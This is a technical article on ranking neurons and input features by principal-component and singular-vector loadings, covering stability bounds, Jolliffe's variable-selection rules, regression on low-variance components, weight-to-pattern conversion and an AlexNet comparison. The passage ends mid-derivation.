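# Ranking neurons and features by principal component and singular vector loadings

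## How loadings become a ranking

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many correlated measurements with a few new ones that keep as much of the original variation as possible. It is based on the singular value decomposition (SVD), a matrix factorisation that works on any rectangular table of numbers. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace PCA back to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, and add that it became practical for data sets of more than trivial size only decades later, with electronic computers.

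Both methods give every variable a number, its loading, on each of a few main directions. In a trained neural network, the variables can be the network's inputs or its internal units, the neurons. One layer may contain thousands of neurons, so a researcher studying how the network works has to choose which to examine first. Sorting them by loading is an easy way to choose, because it requires only recorded activations, or just the weights, and a standard numerical routine. Algebra alone, without an experiment, can partly answer whether the neurons at the top of the list are worth examining first.

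### Neurons, activations and weight matrices

A neural network transforms its input layer by layer. Each layer takes the vector $h$ that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, adds a fixed vector $b$, and passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function $\phi$:

$$h' = \phi(Wh + b).$$

Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$, which then stay fixed, while $h$ and $h'$ change with every input. The vector $h'$ is the layer's activation vector, and each of its coordinates is a neuron. In an image network, which repeats the same computation at every position in the image, a neuron means one channel, the whole map of values that a single filter produces.

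The rows and columns of $W$ also correspond to neurons. Row $i$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$ in the new layer, and column $j$ holds the outgoing weights of neuron $j$ in the previous layer.

A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations. Each neuron's direction is a coordinate axis, but most directions mix many neurons. The activation along a direction $v$ is the dot product of $v$ with the activation vector. PCA and the SVD produce directions, and a ranking by loadings then orders the individual neurons that make up each direction.

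### Principal components and singular vectors

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ inputs through a network and records $p$ neurons in a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Once each column is centred by subtracting its mean, the covariance matrix is $S = X^\top X/(n-1)$, with the neurons' variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.

The first principal component is the unit vector $v$ along which the activations vary most. It maximises $v^\top S v$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Jolliffe and Cadima solve this with a Lagrange multiplier and get $Sv = \lambda v$, so $v$ is an eigenvector of $S$ and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along $v$. Each later component maximises the variance among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the neurons, so a component's "share of variance explained"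 is its eigenvalue divided by that total.

Loadings are easy to interpret in Jolliffe and Cadima's worked example, which uses nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and all nine loadings on it have the same sign, so it represents overall size. The second accounts for 16.7%. The three length measurements have negative loadings on it and the six height and width measurements have positive ones, so it represents an aspect of shape. Together the two components account for over 95% of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that with many more variables, a great number of them commonly have non-trivial loadings on the first few components, which makes the components hard to interpret.

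The SVD writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming vector with the right singular vector $v_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and outputs the left singular vector $u_k$ scaled by the result. The $v_k$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the $u_k$. By convention, the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest.

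For the centred activation table, the right singular vectors are the principal components, and $\sigma_k^2 = (n-1)\lambda_k$. A weight matrix maps $v_k$, a direction in the layer before, to $u_k$, a direction in the layer after, scaled by $\sigma_k$. An SVD of weights needs no data, so a direction can rank first even if no real input produces activity along it.

### What counts as a loading

The loading of neuron $j$ on component $k$, written $v_{jk}$, is the $j$-th entry of the unit-length vector $v_k$. The squared loadings on one component add up to 1, as do the squared loadings of one neuron across all $p$ components.

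Not everyone uses the word this way. Some texts multiply the entry by the component's standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. *On the analysis of clonogenic survival data*, a paper on the radiation resistance of cell lines, gives the result the name "rescaled loadings" and notes that for standardised data they are the correlations between the components and the original variables. *Statistical hypothesis testing of factor loading in principal component analysis* derives the general case. The covariance between a component's score and variable $j$ is $\lambda_k v_{jk}$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

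$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_k}\; v_{jk}}{s_j},$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the variable.

These conventions can change a ranking. Within one component, $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ multiplies every neuron's loading by the same amount, so the order stays the same. Dividing by $s_j$ scales each neuron differently, so a low-variance neuron that correlates strongly with the component can overtake a high-variance neuron that correlates weakly. Summing squared rescaled loadings over several components weights each component by its variance, which may be unintended.

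Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, point out a further ambiguity between weights, which combine the variables into a component's score, and loadings, which measure how strongly each variable is associated with the component. The two are numerically equal in ordinary PCA but not in sparse PCA, a family of variants that force many entries to zero to make components easier to read. One variant produces sparse weights and non-sparse loadings, so a zero weight in that variant doesn't prove that the variable is unrelated to the component.

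### From loadings to scores

The simplest ranking sorts neurons by the absolute value of their loading on the first component. It throws away everything beyond that component. A more general score adds up squared loadings over the first $r$ components and weights each by a power of its singular value:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k^{\alpha}\, v_{jk}^2.$$

With $r = 1$ this gives the same order as the absolute loading. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the strongest components. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) uses the same formula, with $\alpha$ of 1 or 2, on modes that also depend on the network's output.

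Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the leverage score, which counts each of the first $r$ components equally. Leverage scores have a longer history and a better theory than the rest of the family. They are the diagonal entries of the projection onto the top $r$ singular directions, so they add up to $r$ across all neurons. *CUR from a Sparse Optimization Viewpoint* (2010) interprets them as the influence of each column on the best low-rank fit to the data, by analogy with the "hat matrix" that statisticians use to find influential observations in a regression.

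Papailiopoulos, Kyrillidis and Boutsidis (2014), in *Provable Deterministic Leverage Score Sampling*, trace the practice of keeping the columns with the largest scores to a 1972 proposal by Jolliffe, and prove a bound on its error. The method keeps at least $r$ columns, from the top of the ranking down, continuing until their leverage scores add up to more than $r - \varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The squared error of reconstructing the whole table from these columns is then less than $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ times that of the best possible rank-$r$ approximation. For example, with ten components and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the scores must add up to more than 9.5, and the squared error is less than twice that of the best rank-10 approximation.

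The number of columns needed depends on how quickly the scores fall. If 1,000 neurons share the leverage of ten components equally, each scores 0.01, and the total passes 9.5 only after about 950 neurons, so the ranking doesn't identify a useful small set. If the scores fall faster than one over the rank, a small set is enough. Papailiopoulos and colleagues plotted the scores of 16 data sets with ten components each and found such steep decay in many of them, but the data were social networks, purchase records, documents and medical images. Scores computed from neural network activations may not decay as steeply, so a study that selects neurons by leverage should plot its scores. The guarantee also covers only how well the chosen columns reconstruct the table, and doesn't account for what the rest of the network computes from them.

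### When the score is just the variance

For $\alpha = 2$ and all components, the score turns into something much simpler. Write the covariance matrix in terms of its eigenvectors:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \lambda_k\, v_k v_k^\top.$$

Equating the $j$-th diagonal entries on the two sides shows that the variance of neuron $j$ is $\sum_k \lambda_k v_{jk}^2$. The singular values of the centred table satisfy $\sigma_k^2 = (n-1)\lambda_k$, so the score is the neuron's variance times a constant shared by all neurons. It can therefore be computed in a single pass over the data, without the decomposition.

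The same thing happens with weights. From the SVD of $W$ it follows that

$$\sum_k \sigma_k^2 v_{jk}^2 = (W^\top W)_{jj},$$

the squared length of column $j$, which is the total squared outgoing weight of neuron $j$. The left singular vectors give the squared length of the rows, hence the incoming weights.

So a weighted loading score can differ from a ranking by size only if it uses another power or stops before the last component. With $\alpha = 2$, stopping early often changes the ranking little. In units of variance, truncation removes $\sum_{k>r}\lambda_k v_{jk}^2$ from neuron $j$'s score, which is at most $\lambda_{r+1}$ because the squared loadings of a neuron sum to 1. Any two neurons whose variances differ by more than the first omitted eigenvalue therefore keep their order. If a study keeps enough components to explain nearly all the variance, its top neurons will be roughly the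 highest-variance neurons. Any loading score therefore has to improve on a plain ranking by variance, or by column norm for weights.

The other powers add information, but experiments are needed to show whether it is useful. With $\alpha = 0$, a low-variance neuron can score as high as a high-variance one if it dominates one of the first $r$ components. With $\alpha = 1$, the score depends on both the amount of a neuron's variance and how that variance is spread over the components.

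### A worked example with three neurons

In a hypothetical layer of three neurons, neuron A has variance 100 and is independent of the other two. Neurons B and C each have variance 4, and their correlation is 0.9, so their covariance is 3.6. The network's output is B minus C.

The covariance matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 4 & 3.6\\ 0 & 3.6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its first component is A alone, with variance 100. The second is the sum direction $(B + C)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance $4 + 3.6 = 7.6$. The third is the difference direction $(B - C)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance $4 - 3.6 = 0.4$. The output lies entirely along the third component, which accounts for 0.4 of a total variance of 108, less than half a percent. An analyst who kept only enough components to explain 99% of the variance would discard it.

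The usual remedy for variables of unequal scale, as Jolliffe and Cadima describe, is to divide each by its standard deviation before running PCA, which then works on the correlation matrix. In this example, the eigenvalues become 1.9 for the sum of B and C, 1.0 for A, and 0.1 for the difference between B and C. The table gives the scores with and without this scaling, using the standard deviation along each component in place of the singular value.

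| Score | A, raw | B, raw | C, raw | A, standardised | B, standardised | C, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loading on first component | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Leverage, two components | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power 1, all components | 10 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Power 2, all components | 100 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the raw data, A ranks first by every score, though the output does not depend on it. After standardising, B and C lead on the first component, and every neuron's power-2 score over all components is 1 because every neuron now has variance 1. B and C lead because they correlate with each other, so their lead does not show that the ranking finds the neurons that matter to the output. The first component is their sum, and removing it would leave the output unchanged. If the output were A instead, the ranking would stay the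 same and would be wrong.

Standardising is a judgement call in networks. Jolliffe and Cadima find the covariance matrix sensible for the fossil teeth because all the measurements are in the same units. Neurons are harder to compare because their scales are partly arbitrary. In a network whose nonlinearity sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its entry of $b$ by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten increases the neuron's variance a hundredfold without changing the network's behaviour. Standardising removes this arbitrariness, but it also scales up neurons that are rarely active.

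Large-variance directions of this kind occur in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, a language model, and found that an activation's position along the first principal component correlated above 0.999 with its overall length. That component may or may not matter to the model, but a high loading on it mainly indicates that a neuron's value grows with the length of the whole activation.

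The directions with the highest variance are not always the most informative. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used the internal representations of language models to predict recordings of human brain activity during listening. A subspace with 1–3% of the original dimensions predicted the recordings as well as all the dimensions did, while principal components needed substantially more dimensions to do the same. This result doesn't show which directions the models use to produce their own output, because predicting brain activity is a different task.

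### Why loadings can move

A ranking also has to be reproducible when the analysis is repeated on the same network, but the vectors can change between analyses. One reason is that their signs are arbitrary. If $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$, and two software packages may return opposite ones. This doesn't affect rankings by absolute or squared loadings, but it can swap the lists of the most positive and most negative neurons.

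A worse problem arises when two singular values are equal. Any rotation of their vectors within the plane they span is then equally valid, so the individual loadings have no definite value. Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties are common, and with a near tie a small change in the data can rotate the vectors by a large angle. This problem is part of the dispute over whether singular vectors in the language model GPT-2 carry meaning.

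Two neurons are enough to see it. Let their variances be 1.02 and 1.00 and their covariance zero. The first component is then the first neuron, with a loading of exactly 1. Now change the covariance to 0.01. The component turns by

$$\theta = \tfrac12 \arctan\frac{2 \times 0.01}{1.02 - 1.00} = 22.5^\circ,$$

and the loadings become 0.92 and 0.38. Had the variances been 2 and 1, the same change would have turned the component by about 0.6 degrees. A covariance of 0.01 is about the sampling error to expect for two independent neurons of unit variance measured on 10,000 inputs, so this is an ordinary amount of noise.

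What separates the two situations is the spectral gap, the distance between an eigenvalue and its neighbours. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 bounds the angle by the size of the perturbation divided by the gap. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) offers an informal reading in which the perturbation is the noise and the gap is the strength of the signal. In its classical form the theorem is awkward to use, because the gap mixes eigenvalues of the true matrix with eigenvalues of the estimated one. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version with the true eigenvalues only:

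$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert \hat S - S\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{k-1}-\lambda_k,\ \lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})}.$$

Here $\hat S$ is the estimated covariance matrix, $S$ is the true one, and the norm is the largest factor by which their difference can stretch a unit vector. For the first component, only the gap between the first and second eigenvalues matters.

In the two-neuron example the perturbation has norm 0.01. With variances 2 and 1 the bound gives $\sin\theta \le 0.02$, and the true value is 0.01. With variances 1.02 and 1.00 it gives $\sin\theta \le 1$, which holds for any angle. When the gap is small, the bound is usually too loose to show whether the component is right or wrong. The bound also covers the worst case. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) notes that the classical form is sharp in general and derives a better one for noise that is uncorrelated with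 the matrix, so components with a moderate gap may be more reliable than the classical bound suggests.

Yu and colleagues prove a similar inequality for singular vectors, in which the gap is between squared singular values. They also treat groups of components together, which matters a good deal for rankings because the space that the first $r$ components span can be stable even if the individual vectors are not, as long as there is a clear gap after the $r$-th eigenvalue. Leverage scores depend only on that space, so in the example each neuron's leverage over both components stays at 1 however far the vectors turn. A sum of absolute loadings depends on the vectors themselves, so turning two axis-aligned components by 45 degrees raises each neuron's sum from 1 to 1.41. The stability of a ranking therefore depends partly on the choice of score, but a cut-off in the middle of a run of near-equal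 eigenvalues is a bad choice for any score.

### Three tests for a ranking

The algebra does not determine whether the same units would rank highest again, whether people can tell what those units respond to, or whether the network's behaviour depends on them. Each of these must be measured with its own test, and each test needs a comparison.

The easier of two checks on stability is to draw new sets of inputs from the data, recompute the components, and measure the angle between old and new vectors or the overlap between the tops of the two rankings. For text, it is better to resample whole documents because neighbouring words are far from independent. The Pythia-1.4B study computed its confidence intervals from 200 bootstrap samples of articles. Components are less reliable when there are few inputs and many neurons. With 4,000 neurons and 500 inputs, at most 499 components have any variance,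 and Jolliffe and Cadima cite research in which sample components from such data had little resemblance to the true ones.

Retraining is a harder test than resampling, and a ranking can pass the resampling test perfectly but still be specific to one training run. If the same network is trained again from a different random start, neuron 17 in the new network has no connection with neuron 17 in the old one, because swapping two neurons together with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. A comparison therefore first has to match neurons across the two models, for instance by how they respond to the same inputs. Davis–Kahan is little help here because two training runs seldom differ by a small perturbation.

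Calling a unit interpretable means claiming that people, or language models standing in for them, can make sense of it. Typically, a rater sees the inputs or words most strongly associated with the unit and is asked for a common theme. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) automates this for parts of neurons in a language model. A labelling model is given the associated word fragments and real text examples, and it writes a short description. In a second step, a model is given the finished description and writes new sentences that should activate the unit strongly and others that should not. The second step is valuable because it turns the description into a prediction that could prove wrong.

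A high rate of readable units proves little without a control, because raters are good at finding themes, and a language model asked what a list of words has in common will usually name something. The rater therefore should not know which units come from the ranking and which from a control basis, such as random directions or the plain neurons. The ranking should be judged by the difference between its rate of readable units and the control's.

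Testing whether a neuron or direction is causally relevant requires an intervention. In an ablation, the experimenter sets the neuron or direction to zero or to its average and measures the change in the output. For a direction $v$ and an average activation $\bar h$, ablating to the average replaces the activation $h$ with $h - \big(v^\top(h-\bar h)\big)v$, which removes the variation along $v$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation while the model runs and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

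Much of the early practice comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which removed growing sets of neurons from image classifiers and other networks and plotted the fall in accuracy. Contrary to what one might expect, setting a neuron to its mean did more damage in these experiments than setting it to zero, so studies should report which method they used. Removing single neurons tests only the coordinate axes, so the experimenters also added random noise to all neurons at once to probe other directions. A review from the same year, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), reports that most neurons had little effect on accuracy, and that how selectively a neuron responded to one class of image was a poor guide to how much its removal hurt accuracy. Because readable neurons were no more important than unreadable ones, importance has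 to be tested separately from readability.

Later work qualified this. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that a neuron with a small effect on overall accuracy can have a large effect on a single class. It also cites evidence that removing two neurons together often does more harm than the sum of removing each alone, which suggests that each can compensate for the loss of the other. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that ablation tests a network that was trained with the neuron present, so it cannot show whether the network needed such a neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising selectivity during training. They found that networks could largely do without selectivity and sometimes performed better. One neuron may also help represent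 several unrelated things, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses, so removing it disturbs all of them.

Single ablations can also mislead in the three-neuron layer. Setting B to its mean changes the output by an amount with variance 4, five times the output's own variance of 0.8. Setting both B and C to their means produces a change with variance of only 0.8, because the large part they share already cancels in the output. Single ablations therefore overstate the importance of these neurons, whereas they understate the importance of redundant ones. This is a reason to ablate directions and groups as well as single neurons.

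A causal test should compare the direction under test with random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount. A random direction carries, on average, the total variance divided by the number of neurons, which is far less than a leading principal component carries. Removing the component therefore changes the activations much more than removing a random direction, and the size of that change alone would do some damage. To match an ablation, the experimenter scales up the random change until its average squared length equals that of the ablation. In steering, the experimenter adds random vectors of the same length as the vector under test.

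## Input variables ranked by their loadings

Statisticians chose variables by their loadings decades before anyone ranked neurons that way. Their variables were temperatures, prices and household spending, and they often wanted to measure fewer of them. The same methods work on the inputs of a trained model. Because inputs have known meanings, a wrong interpretation is easier to catch than it is with neurons.

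### Rules for keeping and discarding variables

Jolliffe (1972), in *Discarding Variables in a Principal Component Analysis. I*, tested several methods for discarding variables, using artificial data with known redundant variables. Two of the methods, B2 and B4, use loadings and need only one PCA each.

Rule B4 starts with the first component and keeps the variable with the largest absolute loading on it. It does the same for each following component, choosing among the variables not yet kept, until it has one variable for every component the analyst wants to retain. It discards the rest. Rule B2 starts with the component that has the smallest variance, discards the variable with the largest absolute loading on it, and moves up one component at a time. A component with almost no variance is a combination of variables that hardly changes, so any variable with a large loading on it can be computed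 approximately from the others, and deleting it loses little information.

If ten nearly identical variables dominate the first component, ranking variables by their loadings on that component puts all ten at the top. B4 avoids this redundancy by picking only one variable per component.

Lu, Cohen and colleagues (2007) use clustering for the same goal in *Feature Selection Using Principal Feature Analysis*. Their method describes variable $j$ by its row of loadings on the first $q$ components, $(v_{j1}, \dots, v_{jq})$, and drops the signs. It groups these rows into at least $q$ clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together, and keeps the variable whose row is closest to the centre of each cluster. Variables with similar loadings vary in a similar way over the retained components, so one can replace the others. Dropping the signs groups a variable with any whose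 loadings are the same but with every sign reversed, which is sensible, but it also makes the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) identical. If the two components have equal variance, variables with those loadings are uncorrelated over them, so neither can replace the other.

According to Jolliffe's textbook *Principal Component Analysis* (2002), the loading rules B2 and B4 found the best subset of the artificial data more often than the competing methods, but they also picked bad subsets more often, and this pattern was stronger for B4. In *Discarding Variables in a Principal Component Analysis. II* (1973), Jolliffe found five methods satisfactory on four real data sets and none overwhelmingly better than the others.

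In a later test, *Variable Selection in Large Environmental Data Sets Using Principal Components Analysis*, King and Jackson (1999) got less encouraging results when they applied 24 combinations of rule and cut-off to 36 climate variables recorded over 37 years on an island in Lake Huron. They recommend B4 with a cut-off that retains only components with more variance than a random division of the total would give them. This combination kept seven variables, which scored 0.75 on their measure of misfit, where 0 is perfect and anything up to 0.2 counts as good. None of the 24 subsets reached "good" on either of their two measures. Noisy loadings may be part of the reason, since King and Jackson advise three observations per variable for a stable analysis and their initial PCA had about one.

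The chosen set is also far from unique. The textbook describes a search by Cadima and others that scored subsets of 62 variables by how well they reproduced the whole table. The search returned 800 solutions, with scores from 0.8060 to 0.8079, so we can infer very little about a variable from its absence from the winning subset. Bauer and Drabant (2020), in *Principal Loading Analysis*, propose a more cautious criterion that drops a variable only if removing it barely distorts the covariance matrix. They also derive bounds on the sampling noise.

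All of these rules aim to preserve the variation among the inputs, and none uses the target. Applied to the three-neuron layer described earlier, after standardising, B2, B4 and Principal Feature Analysis would all keep neuron A and either neuron B or C. The output is B minus C, and the two kept neurons explain 5% of its variance.

### Low-variance components that predict

Principal component regression brings in the target $y$, but only after the PCA. It replaces the inputs with their scores on the components, $z_k = \sum_j v_{jk} x_j$, and fits a linear model to the scores:

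$$y = \sum_k \gamma_k z_k + \text{error}.$$

The scores are uncorrelated, so least squares estimates each coefficient separately as $\gamma_k = \mathrm{cov}(z_k, y)/\lambda_k$. If the model includes all the components, its predictions are the same as those of ordinary regression on the inputs. The method is useful when the analyst leaves some components out.

The case for leaving out the low-variance ones is about noise. If the errors in $y$ are independent with variance $\tau^2$, the sampling variance of the ordinary regression coefficient of input $j$ is

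$$\tau^2 \sum_k \frac{v_{jk}^2}{\sigma_k^2},$$

which is the weighted loading score of the previous section with $\alpha = -2$. An input with a sizeable loading on a component of tiny variance therefore has a very uncertain coefficient. Deleting that component removes the largest term from the sum. The price is bias, unless the true $\gamma_k$ of the deleted component happens to be zero.

By the early 1980s, some textbooks had turned this into a rule to keep the large components and discard the small ones. Mosteller and Tukey defended the rule by arguing that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe (1982) replied with four counterexamples in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*. In a chemical engineering data set with nine inputs, the eighth component mattered to the regression although it carried only 0.06% of the variance. In an economic data set, two components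 that mattered carried only 0.25% and 0.04%.

The third concerns the onset date of the Indian monsoon, which Kung and Sharif predicted from ten meteorological variables. According to the textbook, the first component accounts for 26% of the variance in the inputs but explains only 3% of the variance in the onset date. The eighth accounts for 3% of the input variance and explains 24% of the variance in the onset date, and the tenth and last accounts for less than 1% and explains 20%. Keeping only the first five components would retain 86% of the input variance but explain only about 30% of the variance in the onset date.

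In Jolliffe's own example, the last principal component accounted for 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of the height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport. The inputs, recorded in 1966–73, were the surface air temperature, the dewpoint (the temperature at which that air would be saturated) and the sea temperature. The last component was roughly the difference between the air temperature and the dewpoint. This difference reflects humidity, which the height of the cloud base depends on. It has a much smaller variance than the sum of the two temperatures because they rise and fall together.

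Jolliffe searched for such cases, so the four examples show that the problem occurs, but not how often. Berk reached the opposite conclusion in 1984 from six data sets. According to the textbook, however, all the inputs in several of these correlated positively with one another and with the target, which nearly guarantees that the first component predicts well. Selecting components by their significance in the regression instead of their variance doesn't fully solve the problem, because the usual tests have less power for low-variance components. The cloud-base case should still worry anyone who ranks a model's inputs by leading components, since it is not unusual for a target to depend on the difference between two similar inputs.

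### Dropping the small loadings

A ranking by loadings can mislead even a researcher who only wants to describe a component. Researchers usually interpret the variables with large loadings and ignore the rest, and Cadima and Jolliffe showed in 1995 how this can fail. Their example, which the textbook repeats, uses the yearly spending of groups of French families on seven foodstuffs. On the second component, bread has a loading of 0.58, vegetables 0.41 and milk 0.63, and no other loading exceeds 0.24 in absolute value. The component looks like an average of spending on bread, vegetables and milk.

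The three loadings make up 90% of the component's squared length, but the truncated version has a correlation of only 0.766 with the full component, or 59% shared variance. Regressing the component on the same three variables gives coefficients of 0.55 for bread, −0.27 for vegetables and 0.73 for milk, and a correlation of 0.964. The coefficient for vegetables is negative although its loading is positive, so the best three-variable description contrasts vegetables with bread and milk rather than averaging all three.

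The discrepancy follows from the algebra in the previous section. The full component is orthogonal to the first component, but the truncated version is not. Because the first component has a larger variance, even a small overlap with it adds a lot of unrelated variation. The negative coefficient for vegetables helps to cancel that overlap.

On the third component, bread has the second-largest loading, 0.40, yet the best subset of three variables leaves it out and reaches a correlation of 0.975 with the component. Cadima and Jolliffe also showed that ranking by the correlation between variable and component, which some texts recommend instead, is unreliable for this purpose. It is safer to regress the component on the variables chosen to describe it and report the correlation.

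### Loading, coefficient and correlation

An input to a model trained on components has at least three numbers that a researcher might call its importance. Its loading $v_{jk}$ describes the inputs alone. Its correlation with the target involves no model. Its coefficient in the model depends on both the loadings and the training, and it follows by substituting the definition of $z_k$ into the regression:

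$$y = \sum_k \gamma_k \sum_j v_{jk} x_j + \text{error} = \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \text{error}, \qquad \beta_j = \sum_k v_{jk}\gamma_k.$$

Multiplying the loadings matrix by the component coefficients gives the coefficients on the inputs, a step called back-projection. If the analyst standardised the inputs first, dividing $\beta_j$, the coefficient on input $j$, by that input's standard deviation returns it to the original units. For a neural network trained on component scores, multiplying by the loadings matrix also converts the first layer's weights into weights on the original inputs, though the later nonlinear layers determine how those weights affect the output.

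*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a hypothetical example in which an input has a large weight but contains none of the signal of interest. There are two recording channels. Input 1 is the signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and input 2 is the disturbance alone. Subtracting input 2 from input 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1), which are equal in magnitude.

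The table shows this for a signal with variance 1 and an independent disturbance with variance 4. The first component accounts for 95% of the input variance but explains 7% of the signal variance, while the second accounts for 5% and explains 93%.

| Quantity | Input 1 (signal plus disturbance) | Input 2 (disturbance) |
|---|---|---|
| Loading on first component | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Loading on second component | 0.66 | −0.75 |
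| Coefficient, first component only | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Coefficient, both components | 1 | −1 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.45 | 0 |

Only the correlation shows that input 2 contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues give another, worse example, in which two classes have different averages in channel 1 but the same average in channel 2. The class label correlates at 0.83 with channel 1 and at 0.04 with channel 2, but the optimal classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because this cancels noise that the channels share and raises the correlation with the label to 0.92.

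### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between backward models, which compute the quantity of interest from the data, and forward models, which express the data in terms of that quantity. A classifier is a backward model, and its weights describe how to extract the signal. To learn where the signal is present, one needs the corresponding forward model, whose coefficients they call a pattern. The conversion, as *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to a speech decoder, is

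$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1},$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the model's outputs. For a single output $\hat y$, the entry for input $j$ is $\mathrm{cov}(x_j, \hat y)/\mathrm{var}(\hat y)$, the slope from regressing the input on the output. In the two-channel example the covariances are $5 - 4 = 1$ and $4 - 4 = 0$, so the weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0).

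Patterns have a simple relation to loadings. Since $\Sigma_x v_k = \lambda_k v_k$, a model trained on components has

$$\mathrm{cov}(x_j, \hat y) = \sum_k v_{jk}\,\lambda_k \gamma_k,$$

whereas back-projection gives $\sum_k v_{jk}\gamma_k$. The pattern weights each component by its variance as well as its coefficient, so low-variance components that serve to cancel noise count for less.

A pattern describes what the model extracts, which may differ from what it was meant to extract. If the model in the example uses only the first component, its output is mostly disturbance, and its pattern is proportional to the loadings, with 8.5 for input 1 and 7.5 for input 2. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, which predicts people's age from brain connectivity, similarly distinguishes an input's covariance with the predicted age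 from its correlation with the actual age. In an ordinary least-squares fit, an input has the same covariance with the prediction as with the target on the training data, because the residuals are uncorrelated with every input. The two covariances differ when the analyst drops components or penalises large weights.

Patterns also vary with the data, so they need the same stability checks as loadings. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* averages them over 40 splits of the data. This makes the estimate more stable, but the average alone does not show how much the ranking changed between splits. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only their absolute values because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the experimenter labels the classes.

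A nonzero pattern shows that an input and the model's output vary together, but not that the input causes the target. Which causal conclusions are justified depends on the experiment. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) argues that knowing whether a model is forward or backward is not enough to settle this, and gives separate rules for experiments that present a stimulus and those that record a response. If the experimenter assigns stimuli at random, a channel that varies with the stimulus must be affected by it, directly or through other channels. If the target is the subject's later response, the channel and the response may vary together only because they share a cause.

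The weights are a better guide than the patterns to what causes the model's own output. Input 2 has a pattern of zero, but raising it by one unit while holding input 1 fixed lowers the output by one. Setting input 2 to its mean leaves the disturbance in the output, an error with variance 4, four times the variance of the signal. Shuffling input 2 across examples raises the error variance to 8 because it adds a second, unrelated disturbance. A model retrained without input 2 would learn to shrink input 1 to a fifth of its value and have an error variance of 0.8. An ablation would therefore correctly show that the trained model relies heavily on input 2, but a researcher would be wrong to take this as evidence that input 2 contains signal.

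## Principal components compared with neurons in image classifiers

Unlike the inputs in the previous section, neurons have no names, so someone has to find out what they respond to. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing what to look at in a layer, which are to take the neurons with the highest variance or the principal components with the highest variance. It tests both on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

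Before it was published, the comparison appeared in Dey's 2021 thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*. It grew out of a 2020 workshop paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, which studied a different network.

Ranking neurons by variance gives the same order as ranking them by the weighted loading score with $\alpha = 2$ over all components. The study therefore also compares principal components with one ranking of neurons based on their loadings on those components.

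### From activations to image patches

A convolutional layer produces an activation vector at every position in an image, with one entry per channel. Dey and colleagues run many ImageNet images through the network and keep one vector from each, taken at a random position. They vary the position because always using the centre would favour whatever photographs tend to show there, and they keep only one vector because storing every position would take too much memory. A fully connected layer has no positions, so each image gives one vector. In AlexNet they record the values before the nonlinearity. They then apply PCA to the collected vectors to find the components.

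Dey and colleagues used a million images for the 2020 version. With that many images, the leading components should barely change on a new sample unless their eigenvalues are nearly equal.

A component is a list of loadings, which means nothing to a viewer. To turn it into pictures, the researchers place evenly spaced points along it, from the lowest to the highest value in the sample:

$$h_t = \bar h + t\,v_k,$$

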